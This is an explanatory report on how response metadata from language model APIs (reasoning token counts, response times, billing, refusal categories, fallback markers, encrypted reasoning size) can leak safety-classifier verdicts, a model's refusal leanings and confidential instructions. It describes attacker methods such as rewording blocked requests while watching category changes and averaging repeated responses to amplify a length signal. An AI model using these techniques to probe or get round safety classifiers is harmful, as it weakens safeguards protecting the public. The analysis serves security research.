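# Reasoning Token Counts, Response Times and Other Metadata as Side Channels in Language Model Services

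## What a response reveals besides its text

A language model service runs a large language model on a company's computers and answers requests over the internet. Each reply contains text and response metadata, which describes how the service produced the text: the number of tokens the model generated, the price, the time it took, a code for why generation stopped, the name of the model that answered, and sometimes an encrypted attachment of measurable size. This metadata has mattered more since 2024, when the leading services began to sell reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The services withhold that reasoning but still report or reveal its length. The question is whether an outsider can use such quantities to learn something about a service's safety decisions that the visible answer does not disclose.

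### One request, from arrival to bill

A customer might send a question to a reasoning model through an API, the interface that other software uses to access the model. The service first splits the question into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes.

Many services run a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs and can stop a response. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one such system from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. All traffic is checked by a probe, a detector that reads the main model's internal activations and needs very little computation. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a more powerful classifier, which looks at the request and the answer together. Anthropic reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for its previous system, and that it refused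 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. Most of the saving comes from running the more powerful classifier only on suspicious exchanges. The amount of computation therefore depends on how suspicious an exchange looks, and the side channels discussed below rely on this kind of dependence.

Next the model reasons. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that reasoning is ordinary generated text, set apart from the final answer by special markers, and that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show it in full. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude models in "adaptive" mode determine how deeply to reason for each request and may skip reasoning when the request is simple.

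The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the service often streams it to the customer as it is written. The time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of output. Screening continues while the answer streams. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers responses that a classifier cuts off partway, and OpenAI served two of its GPT-5.6 models with classifiers that monitor activations and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. After a block, some services can use a fallback, which means passing the request to a different, usually less capable, model.

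The customer receives the text and a short record. Every successful response from Anthropic's API includes a stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, and the sample response there also lists input and output tokens. OpenAI also counts the hidden reasoning tokens separately. The sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. That leaves 162 for the answer and its formatting, so this customer pays for about seven times as much output as it can read. Google reports the equivalent number for its Gemini models in a separate field. Anthropic's billed output includes the full reasoning, so a customer can estimate the number of hidden tokens by subtracting the visible ones from the total.

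The reply often also contains the reasoning itself, in encrypted form. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains that many API conversations do not run as persistent sessions on the provider's side. The customer's software therefore has to send the history back with each new request, including the earlier reasoning the model needs to continue. Encryption prevents the customer from reading or altering that reasoning. Green also noticed that the encrypted block is larger when the model thinks harder.

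### Why providers hide reasoning and still charge for it

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, from the start. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model as reasons. For monitoring, a company might want to read a model's reasoning for signs that the model is manipulating its user. That works only if the reasoning is candid, so the company must not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things the company does not want users to see, so the company hides it. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports the value of monitoring reasoning, describing it as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

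The competitive reason for hiding reasoning has become more pressing. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and written-out reasoning makes good training material. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In one technique, which Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. No setting in Anthropic's API now returns the raw reasoning. Customers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. OpenAI discards encrypted reasoning when a customer moves it to another model family or organisation, and lists this among its safeguards against distillation.

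Neither reason seems to call for hiding how *long* the reasoning was, and providers have a commercial reason to disclose it. The model has to generate both the reasoning and the answer, and providers charge for both. Google says it bases the price on the full reasoning, even though its API returns only a summary. OpenAI warns that a request may reach its token limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays but receives no visible answer. That customer has little except the reasoning token count to check the bill against.

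### Side channels

Applicants to American universities could once guess the decision from the thickness of the envelope, because an acceptance came with forms to fill in and a rejection was a single sheet. The thickness was a side channel, an unintended route by which something observable reveals something meant to stay hidden. Side channels have a long history in cryptography. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how attackers learned to extract secret keys from a device's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing.

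Encryption does not close this route, because encryption works like the envelope. For TLS, the standard protection of web traffic, McDonald and Bar Or give the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where C is a small constant overhead. Anyone who sees the encrypted data can work out roughly how much text it contains.

For a reasoning model, the reasoning-token count, the delay, the bill and the size of the encrypted block all measure roughly the same thing, the amount of reasoning, some exactly and others noisily. The model generates its tokens in sequence, so more reasoning takes longer. The charge for output is the number of tokens multiplied by a rate, and the encrypted block grows with the text inside it. A provider that deletes the token count from its responses therefore still leaves the other three measures available.

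### Three things the safety state can mean

"Safety state" here means the hidden condition of the system that is relevant to safety. It covers three separate secrets, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

*The classifier's verdict* comes from software separate from the model. It records whether a request or an output was flagged, sometimes with a label for the policy area. The service acts on the verdict immediately.

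*The model's own leaning to refuse or comply* is a matter of degree. Training alone, without a classifier, makes a model decline some requests, and a model may also comply after deliberating at length about whether it should. This leaning isn't recorded anywhere, so a researcher has to estimate it, for instance by repeating a request many times and counting the refusals. Anthropic's billing guide also distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, even though both produce the stop reason "refusal". A classifier may stop an answer that the model would have given, but the classifier's decision and the model's leaning are not independent. Anthropic's probe reads the model's own activations, which can show a pattern resembling "this seems harmful" before the model has formulated a response.

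*Confidential instructions* are text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages and tells the model to keep private, such as a list of subjects to avoid. They usually belong to the developer of an app, and the provider may have no stake in them. An outsider can get the model to reason about these instructions more directly than about the other secrets, and Green used this to recover a short secret from the amount of reasoning.

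A classifier may block a request before the model begins to reason, which leaves no reasoning tokens to count. Evidence that token counts leak confidential instructions therefore does not establish that they also leak a classifier's verdict.

### Who can observe what

How much this matters depends on the observer's position. A black-box attacker can send requests and observe responses but cannot see weights, activations or hidden reasoning. This attacker may be a direct API customer or a user of someone else's app. The other observers in the table do not take part in the conversation.

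| Observer | Reads the answer? | Metadata within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paying API customer | Yes | Token counts, price, stop reason, answering model, size of encrypted reasoning, timing |
| End user of an app built on the API | Yes, as the app displays it | Waiting time and the pace of the text; anything more only if the app passes it on |
| Network eavesdropper | No | Size and timing of encrypted packets |
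| Tenant sharing hardware | No | Response times of the tenant's own requests, which other customers' activity can change |
| Reader of logs and bills | Not from billing records | Usage and cost by project, user, API key and model, after the event |

Unlike the customer, an app user normally sees no token count, but they can still time the model's responses in a chat window. Green got a signal very similar to the token count from response times.

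The eavesdropper in McDonald and Bar Or is an internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi, who can record the encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt it. The tenant sharing hardware cannot see anyone else's traffic. But some services cache the processed form of recent prompts, so a new prompt that begins like a recent one comes back faster. Tenants can test guesses about what other people have asked by timing their own prompts. The reader of logs and bills might be an administrator or an accountant. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* describes exports that go back a year and can separate usage by user and by API key.

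A leak can cause two kinds of harm, depending on the observer's position. The API customer and the app user generally wrote the request themselves but don't know what the service decided about it, so a leak to them weakens a safeguard or exposes a developer's instructions. The other observers are trying to learn about someone else's conversation, so a leak to them is mainly a loss of privacy.

### When metadata counts as a leak

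Metadata matters only for what it reveals beyond the visible answer. For example, if a model always reasoned for a long time before refusing and only briefly before answering, its reasoning-token count would predict refusals perfectly but would be useless to an attacker who had already read the refusal.

Information theory has an exact expression for this. Let S be the safety state, M the metadata, and Y what the observer can already read, namely the visible answer and, if the observer wrote it, the request. The quantity of interest is the conditional mutual information

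I(S; M | Y) = H(S | Y) − H(S | Y, M).

H is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula takes the uncertainty about the safety state that remains after reading the answer and subtracts what remains after also seeing the metadata. If the result is zero, the metadata adds no information about the safety state beyond what the answer gives.

If the response text Y is a plain refusal and S is whether the service refused, Y determines S, so H(S | Y) is zero and metadata cannot reduce it further. If S is instead whether the classifier or the model refused, the same text may leave S uncertain, and metadata could then reduce that uncertainty.

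Suppose that a particular bland, helpful answer is equally likely to follow reasoning in which the model nearly refused and reasoning in which refusal never came up. Someone who sees only the answer has one bit of uncertainty about which kind of reasoning produced it. If the token count lets them guess correctly 90% of the time in both cases, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the count has leaked about 0.53 bits.

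Y includes the request because the attacker already knows it, and the request itself can explain differences in length. Hard questions take more reasoning than easy ones, so a gap in length between dangerous and harmless requests may reflect only difficulty. An eavesdropper can read neither the request nor the answer, so Y is empty and the quantity becomes I(S; M). The same delay can therefore reveal a lot to an eavesdropper but nothing new to the customer who sent the request.

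Experiments mostly report AUC or balanced accuracy, which are easier to estimate than bits. The AUC is the chance that a score, such as the token count, ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of a yes-or-no rule's accuracies on the two classes. It is useful when one class is rare, because ordinary accuracy can then be misleading. If a classifier flags 10 requests in 1,000, a rule that always guesses "not flagged" is 99% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

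Both measures ignore how rare the positive cases are, which can mislead in the other direction. A rule that correctly classifies 90% of each class has a balanced accuracy of 0.9. On those 1,000 requests, it would pick out 9 of the 10 flagged ones and 99 of the others, so only one in twelve of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or's eavesdropper searches for rare conversations in mostly ordinary traffic, so they use a different measure that accounts for false alarms.

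AUC and balanced accuracy measure what metadata reveals beyond the visible answer Y only if the experimenter compares responses whose visible answers look alike. Metadata could separate refusals from ordinary answers with an AUC of 0.95 even when I(S; M | Y) is zero, because the text already shows which responses are refusals. An AUC of 0.7 among answers that read the same would be a real leak.

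## Safety verdicts reported in the response

Providers report some safety decisions directly, so outsiders don't have to infer them. When a classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the customer's software receives a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a label for the policy area. Developers use these fields to decide what to do next, such as whether to try another model. An attacker has reason to measure delays or token counts only when the provider doesn't report the decision.

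### Anthropic's refusal record

The sample refusal in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* contains no text. Its usage record shows 412 input tokens and no output tokens, and its category is "cyber", which covers malware and exploit development. The other four categories are "bio" (biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods), "frontier_llm" (help with developing competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (requests that the model write out its hidden reasoning) and "general_harms" (the rest of the usage policy). If a refusal fits none of these, the category field is empty.

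The labels are recent. In September 2025, Anthropic told developers to look for the stop reason and charged them for output up to the refusal. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic publicly documented the categories on 28 May 2026, when there were only "cyber" and "bio". It added "reasoning_extraction" on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model open to all customers. Also in June, Anthropic promised to report blocks on frontier model development after a dispute over unannounced safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the dispute at the time.

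A category describes what a classifier detected and is weak evidence about the person who sent the request. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A biologist whose question comes back labelled "bio" can learn something about where the boundary lies, but the label gives anyone else who sees it very little information about the biologist's intentions.

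### Which layer refused

According to Anthropic's current guide, a response blocked by a classifier has the stop reason "refusal", while a refusal written by the model is a standard text response. Requests that fail input or copyright checks return an error with code 400. Software can therefore tell which layer acted without reading the text.

The stop reason adds more information when a block comes partway through a response. A response blocked before any output is empty, which already distinguishes it from a written refusal. If the text breaks off after two sentences, the customer might suspect either a classifier or a token limit, and the stop reason shows which it was.

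Anthropic's documents have not always agreed on this point. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) gives classifier blocks and the model's own refusals the same stop reason, "refusal", and uses the category to show which classifier acted. An empty category could then mean either an unlabelled block or the model's own decision. The current guide probably describes present behaviour better, since Anthropic's current list of stop reasons also attributes "refusal" to safety classifiers.

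Anthropic warns that resending a blocked request to the same model usually results in another refusal, and recommends using a different model instead. An attacker can tell from the form of the refusal which of two defences blocked the request.

### When a fallback model answers

A customer can ask the API to retry blocked requests on a fallback model. The response then includes the name of the model that answered, and a marker in the content shows where the output switches from one model to another. Only a classifier block triggers this retry, not a rate limit, an overload or a server error, so the marker is firm evidence that a classifier blocked the request.

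Anthropic's current *Refusals and fallback* page shows a "trigger" field in the marker that contains the declined attempt's category, and the reference for Anthropic's Ruby software library lists the same field. In the page's June 2026 version, the marker held only the names of the two models, not the reason. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its evaluation software Inspect, is out of date on this point because it still says the API does not report the category when a fallback serves the request.

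The usage record covers each attempt separately. In Anthropic's sample, the first model read 535 tokens and wrote none, and the fallback model read 412 and wrote 264. If the block comes partway through an answer and the customer isn't streaming, the API discards the unfinished text but keeps its token count in the record. The customer can then see how far the first model got, which the visible answer does not show. A high count suggests that the model was complying when the classifier stopped it. It is only a rough sign, because the model may have spent those tokens deliberating. (Since 27 May 2026, Anthropic has also reported reasoning tokens in a field of their own, so customers no longer need to estimate them by subtraction.)

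A verdict can also leave traces in later turns. For about an hour after a fallback, the API tries to send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model, to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail. These later responses have no marker because no model declined them, but their usage records still show a fallback attempt and no attempt by the model the customer requested. The response to even a harmless follow-up, such as a request to put the answer in a table, can therefore reveal the earlier block.

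Since July 2026, customers have also been able to let Anthropic choose the fallback model based on the refusal category. Anthropic does not publish this routing for each model. If different categories lead to different models, even an app user who sees only the answering model's name can narrow down the category.

### What a block costs

Billing also depends on the refusal category. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any output. On 24 September it resumed charging for them in three categories where it measures few false positives, "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's stated purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards, since each failed attempt now costs money.

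As a result, the price depends on the verdict. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a 412-token request would cost about 0.4 cents if the category were "bio" and nothing if it were "cyber". Anyone who can match a request to its charge can sort early blocks into two groups without seeing the labels. The list of billed categories also reveals that Anthropic is less confident about its early "cyber" blocks than about its "bio" ones.

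UK AISI notes, for example, that Inspect's cost estimates leave out the charge for an early block when a fallback serves the request. The estimate is therefore lower than the bill for the three billed categories, and the gap would indicate that the block fell in one of them.

Retrying on another model has a further cost, because the new model has to build its own cached copy of the conversation. According to Bricken and colleagues, building a copy costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, while reading an existing one costs a tenth of it. Anthropic's fallback credit lets the customer pay the lower rate. For a 100,000-token conversation on Claude Opus 4.8, at $5 per million tokens, that means 5 cents instead of at least 62 cents. On Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, the refusal comes with a credit token that the customer can redeem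 within five minutes. The credit token is missing if the blocked request used no cached text, so its absence reflects the state of the cache and not the seriousness of the verdict.

### OpenAI and Microsoft Azure

OpenAI spreads its signals over more fields, and most carry less detail. When a response is incomplete, OpenAI gives a reason, which can be "content_filter", but doesn't name the policy area. Refusals have their own content type, separate from ordinary output text, so software can recognise a refusal without interpreting its wording. Customers can also request OpenAI's moderation results for the input and the output.

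OpenAI has a separate error code for cybersecurity, "cyber_policy". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes it mainly as a response to accumulated activity. If suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI temporarily revokes access and later requests return the error, so the customer may learn only that something in their recent traffic looked suspicious. For customers with zero data retention, whose requests OpenAI does not keep, a single suspicious request may also trigger the error, which can arrive in the middle of a stream. These customers can therefore learn the verdict on an individual request.

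OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists delaying the streamed answer while the company runs additional checks as a mild first step against users who may be violating its policies. The text starts late if the checks pass and never appears if they fail. A late answer reads like any other, so the delay may be the customer's only evidence that OpenAI had doubts. However, long reasoning or a busy server can cause a similar delay, and the doubts may concern the user's history more than the latest request. In more serious cases, OpenAI blocks the individual user's identifier, and all later requests under it return an "identifier blocked" error.

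App users may see a notice that their request needs additional checks. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* quotes this message and says that it does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. An older version disclosed more, telling users that their conversations had "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity or biological risk.

OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* covers a different kind of danger, such as unintended data access or destruction. Each alert has a type and usually a short reason. OpenAI derives the reason from the type, so it cannot add any information about the underlying detection. In the sample, the type is "potentially_unintended_data_access" and the reason is the same phrase written as a sentence.

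Microsoft serves OpenAI models through Azure with its own filters. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, the service blocks any prompt or answer that exceeds the severity threshold for a risk category and returns an error identifying the category. Customers can configure these policies, so they can also infer from a block that the severity was above a threshold they may have set themselves. The filter often protects a customer's app from its own users, so there is little reason to keep its verdicts from that customer. Anthropic's labels, by contrast, go to the same party whose requests the classifier restricts.

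| Provider | Field | What it discloses | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop reason "refusal" | A classifier stopped the exchange | API customer |
| Anthropic | Refusal category | The policy area, if it has a name | API customer |
| Anthropic | Fallback marker | The model that declined, the model that took over and the category | API customer using fallback |
| Anthropic | Usage record by attempt | Tokens read and written by each model, including one that declined | API customer using fallback |
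| OpenAI | Incomplete reason "content_filter" | A filter cut the response short | API customer |
| OpenAI | Error "cyber_policy" | Suspicious cybersecurity activity, in one request or in recent traffic | API customer |
| OpenAI | Moderation results | An assessment of the input and the output | API customer who requested it |
| OpenAI | Safety alert | The type of activity and whether OpenAI registered a block | The API project concerned |
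| OpenAI | Notice of an additional check | The request or account received extra scrutiny | User of ChatGPT or Codex |
| Microsoft | Filter error | The risk category that exceeded its threshold | API customer |
| AWS, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Redacted reasoning block | Safety systems had flagged some of the reasoning | API customer, until the model's retirement |

### Redacted reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

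The last row of the table describes an older signal that was more revealing because it could accompany an ordinary answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning to customers. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, Anthropic's safety systems occasionally flagged some of that reasoning. Anthropic then encrypted part or all of it and returned it as a "redacted_thinking" block. The model could still use the encrypted reasoning and went on to answer.

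Two answers could therefore read the same while only one came with a redacted block. The metadata then added information that the visible answer lacked, although the block did not show what had triggered the flag. The disclosure was deliberate, and AWS suggested wording that developers could show their users, explaining that some reasoning had been "automatically encrypted for safety reasons".

Claude 4, released in May 2025, changed this. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the newer models return a summary of their reasoning and always encrypt the full text. Encryption therefore no longer indicates that reasoning was flagged, though the size of the encrypted block still varies.

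The old signal may not have disappeared completely. AWS says that Claude 4 models do not produce redacted blocks, but Anthropic's current guide, which covers models as new as Claude Fable 5.2, warns developers that the API might return them. The warning could be left over from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in February 2026, or it could describe rare cases on newer models.

### Deliberate disclosure and side channels

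Anthropic provides a refusal category to tell the customer the safety verdict, so the category is not a side channel. The charge for an early block, the choice of fallback model and the delay before an answer have other purposes, but they depend on the verdict and can reveal it to someone who never receives the category. Publishing the billing rules makes the verdict easier to infer from the bill, but the bill is still a side channel because it isn't intended to report the verdict.

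The charge adds no information for an API customer who already has the category, but it may be the best evidence available to someone who sees only the bill. It might also be the best evidence for every customer if Anthropic removed the label but kept its billing rules, because early "bio" blocks would still cost money and early "cyber" blocks would still be free.

A category also reveals more than a bare refusal, which shows only that some classifier fired. Anthropic's five categories and the empty value make six possible outcomes, so the label can add at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. It usually adds far less because the customer knows what the request was about. For example, a customer whose obvious request for malware is blocked already expects the label "cyber". If a request combines machine learning with biology, and the customer considers "bio" and "frontier_llm" equally likely, the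 label adds one bit.

Category labels are more useful to an attacker over repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker rewords a blocked request and the service blocks it again. If all refusals look alike, the attacker can't tell whether the same classifier fired twice or the new wording passed one classifier and triggered another. A change of category would indicate the latter. The feedback is still coarse, because Anthropic's refusal record contains no score to show how close a request came to passing.

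## Whether reasoning length reveals a leaning to refuse

The length of the hidden reasoning might serve as the score that Anthropic's refusal record lacks, at least for the model's own decisions. If a model reasons longer when it comes close to refusing, the reasoning-token count would reveal near-refusals that aren't visible in the final answer.

Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no study in which an outsider inferred a current commercial model's leaning to refuse from reasoning length alone. Green's experiment recovered a secret rather than a safety decision, and researchers who inferred refusals from generation time on shared hardware studied an observer who can't read the answer. Most of the evidence on length and refusal comes from small open-weight models. Length and refusal are often related in these models, but nobody has shown that length reveals anything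 the visible answer doesn't.

### Why length might follow the decision

A clear refusal takes little reasoning because the model only has to recognise that the request is forbidden and decline, whereas a model that complies also has to plan the answer. A borderline request gives the model more to reason about, such as what the user probably wants and whether the policy allows it.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gives some support to the idea that reasoning length reveals a leaning to refuse. It describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to reason about safety before answering, and reports its average reasoning length on four groups of harmful prompts. The model used 290 tokens on hate speech, 306 on help with crimes, 372 on potentially inappropriate topics and 457 on requests for advice it may not be qualified to give. However, the visible answers also got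 longer, from 165 tokens on hate speech to 609 on unqualified advice, so anyone who could read the answers could already see much of this pattern. The paper also averages by topic and doesn't separate refusals from compliance.

Longer reasoning may also do little to change a refusal. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared short safety reasoning with a more elaborate kind that lists alternative readings of the user's intent. The extra reasoning rarely changed whether the request was judged harmful. This helps explain why clear refusals can be brief, but it also makes length a weaker signal, since long and short reasoning can lead to the same judgement.

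Two studies found that models wrote more when they complied with harmful requests. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that unsafe responses to harmful prompts tended to be longer than safe ones. But they counted reasoning and answer together, and a full set of instructions is naturally longer than a refusal. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) counted only the thinking and found that it was longer before harmful answers in small Qwen3 models, distilled DeepSeek models, and closed models from the Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek families.

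Yang's result comes closest to showing a length signal on commercial systems, but the evidence consists of scatter plots, with no effect size or AUC, and the services date from 2025. The plots also compare harmful answers with safe ones, which a reader can tell apart without counting tokens.

Reasoning length may also partly cause compliance. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) capped the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models at lower and lower limits, from 1,024 tokens down to single digits. On one set of harmful prompts, the share that the models answered fell almost steadily with the limit and was lowest with no reasoning. On a more adversarial set, the share hardly changed until the limit dropped below about 32 tokens. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that DeepSeek-R1 models became safer both when prevented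 from thinking and when forced to continue well past the point where they would have stopped.

Reasoning length could follow two patterns, only one of which would tell an attacker something new. If planning an answer uses the most tokens, length mainly indicates compliance, which the answer already shows. If clear refusals and clear compliance are both brief and borderline cases take longest, length indicates how close the request was to the boundary between refusal and compliance, which the answer may not show. None of these studies tested for this second pattern.

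### When the model settles on an outcome

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) give reasons to doubt that a model deliberates over a request until it reaches a decision. If it did, the token count would measure how long the decision took. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of several thousand harmful and harmless prompts, they generated one response and had four safety classifiers vote on whether it was a refusal.

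They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the outcome from the hidden state (the model's internal numbers) at the first reasoning token. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.95, and the balanced accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88. The first word the model wrote was almost useless as a predictor, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.60 when they pooled harmful and harmless prompts. The information was in the model before the reasoning began, but a black-box attacker can't see the hidden state, and these results don't show that the information affects the token count.

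In a second experiment, Ri and colleagues generated eight reasoning traces for each prompt, cut each trace off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and had the model write eight final answers from each stopping point. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of uncertainty is the average of

4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Tossing a fair coin eight times would give 0.875 on average. All four models were below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning. For comparison, a stopping point from which 5% of answers refuse scores 0.19. The outcome rarely changed after that.

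About four-fifths of the tokens therefore come after the outcome is nearly fixed. Their number could still differ between refusals and compliance, because the model may use them to plan an answer or restate a policy. But the total would mostly reflect what the model writes after settling on an outcome, and would be a poor measure of how hard the choice was.

Even the full text of the reasoning is poor evidence of hesitation. Ri and colleagues had three commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. When the researchers generated 100 final answers from before and after each switch, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on whether the model refused. A model can write several paragraphs of apparent doubt, adding several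 hundred tokens to the count, without becoming more likely to refuse.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, attribute a larger role in refusals to the reasoning. They used 1,946 prompts, including borderline ones, and generated five reasoning traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. For many prompts, the scores varied considerably between traces but very little between answers from the same trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the trace almost completely determined the score, with an average standard deviation of only 0.003 among answers from the same trace.

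They then looked more closely at prompts where the trace made the most difference. For a distilled Llama model, the outcome was often settled within the first sentence of the trace. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

The two papers are easier to reconcile because they make different comparisons. Ri and colleagues' predictor uses one response per prompt, so it can do well by identifying which prompts the model usually refuses. In their closer analysis, Yamaguchi and colleagues select prompts that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. An attacker already knows the prompt, so these mixed prompts are better for testing whether the length of a particular trace adds information beyond the prompt.

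In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to estimate from hidden states how likely a refusal was at each point in a model's reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. These models had an internal leaning to refuse for most of their reasoning but complied, so their answers didn't reveal the earlier leaning. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4 and a thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no such drop.

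Somebody who read only the compliant answer would not know that the model had earlier leaned towards refusing. The collapse of that leaning takes only a few tokens, so it barely affects the count. The length would reveal the leaning only if it made the preceding reasoning longer or shorter, and Yin and colleagues did not measure whether it does. They did find that cutting the reasoning short made the collapse smaller and refusals more common.

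Extra reasoning affects refusal differently across models. When Ri and colleagues varied how much their models could think, most tended to comply more as they thought more, but GPT-OSS-20B refused more, on both harmful and harmless prompts. An attacker who learned how reasoning length relates to refusal in one model could therefore get the direction wrong in another.

### Other causes of long reasoning

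Length depends on the difficulty of the task, but it also varies a great deal when the same task is repeated. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports high variation in chat, coding and reasoning tasks after running each prompt 20 times on two models, one of them a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

Some of this variation depends on the first word of the reasoning. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took reasoning traces for school mathematics problems, replaced only the first word, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged and let the model continue. In the smallest model, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. Replacing a word associated with short reasoning with "Okay" lengthened the remainder from 48 tokens to 510. The model picks its first word partly at random, and in Ri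 and colleagues' models that word barely predicted whether a refusal would follow. The first word may therefore be a large source of noise unrelated to safety.

Reasoning length also depends on the customer's settings. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports median reasoning of 126 tokens for OpenAI's Sol and 4,042 for GPT-5.4 mini, both on the setting "high". At its low setting, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used no thinking tokens in 19% of its answers in one experiment and 22% in another. An answer without reasoning might show that the request was simple for the model, but a count of zero cannot show finer differences. API customers can hold the setting fixed, but users of somebody else's app often don't know what it is.

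The relationship between reasoning length and accuracy can reverse with a model's effort setting. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, collected 25 responses to each question in several tests and compared token counts with accuracy. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B was +0.50 at low effort and −0.96 at high effort. These figures come from averages over five groups of responses, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single responses, but the change of sign is hard to dismiss. The relationship also depends on training. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy in some model families and has no relation to accuracy in others.

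Reasoning length could predict accuracy better than it predicts refusal, or the reverse. Anyone using a rule that links length to refusal would still need to test it separately for each model and setting, and again after each update.

Topic is a more awkward problem because it affects refusal directly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts that had the same meaning but avoided those words. Technical security questions may also need more reasoning than everyday ones. If so, length would predict refusal in a comparison of the two kinds of question, even if the leaning to refuse had no effect on length and the attacker learned nothing beyond the topic.

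### What repetition can and cannot remove

An attacker can reduce some of the noise by sending the same request many times and averaging the response lengths. Suppose the attacker compares responses to requests the model nearly refused with responses to requests where refusal never came up, and the visible answers look alike. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) found, from 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, that response lengths have a long upper tail. A few very long responses would therefore dominate the averages, so it makes sense to compare logarithms of length instead.

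Suppose further that the log-lengths in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages differ by half a standard deviation. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 1.65 in length, this is a difference of about 28%, such as 640 tokens against 500. The AUC is then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the difference in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random responses, and the difference between them has twice the variance of either one. With d = 0.5, the AUC is Φ(0.354), or about 0.64. One response is weak evidence.

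Averaging over n responses divides the standard deviation by √n, which multiplies d by √n. With 25 responses, d rises from 0.5 to 2.5, the AUC is about 0.96, and the best achievable balanced accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.89. A leak that is nearly useless with one response could therefore become serious if an attacker is willing to pay for 25.

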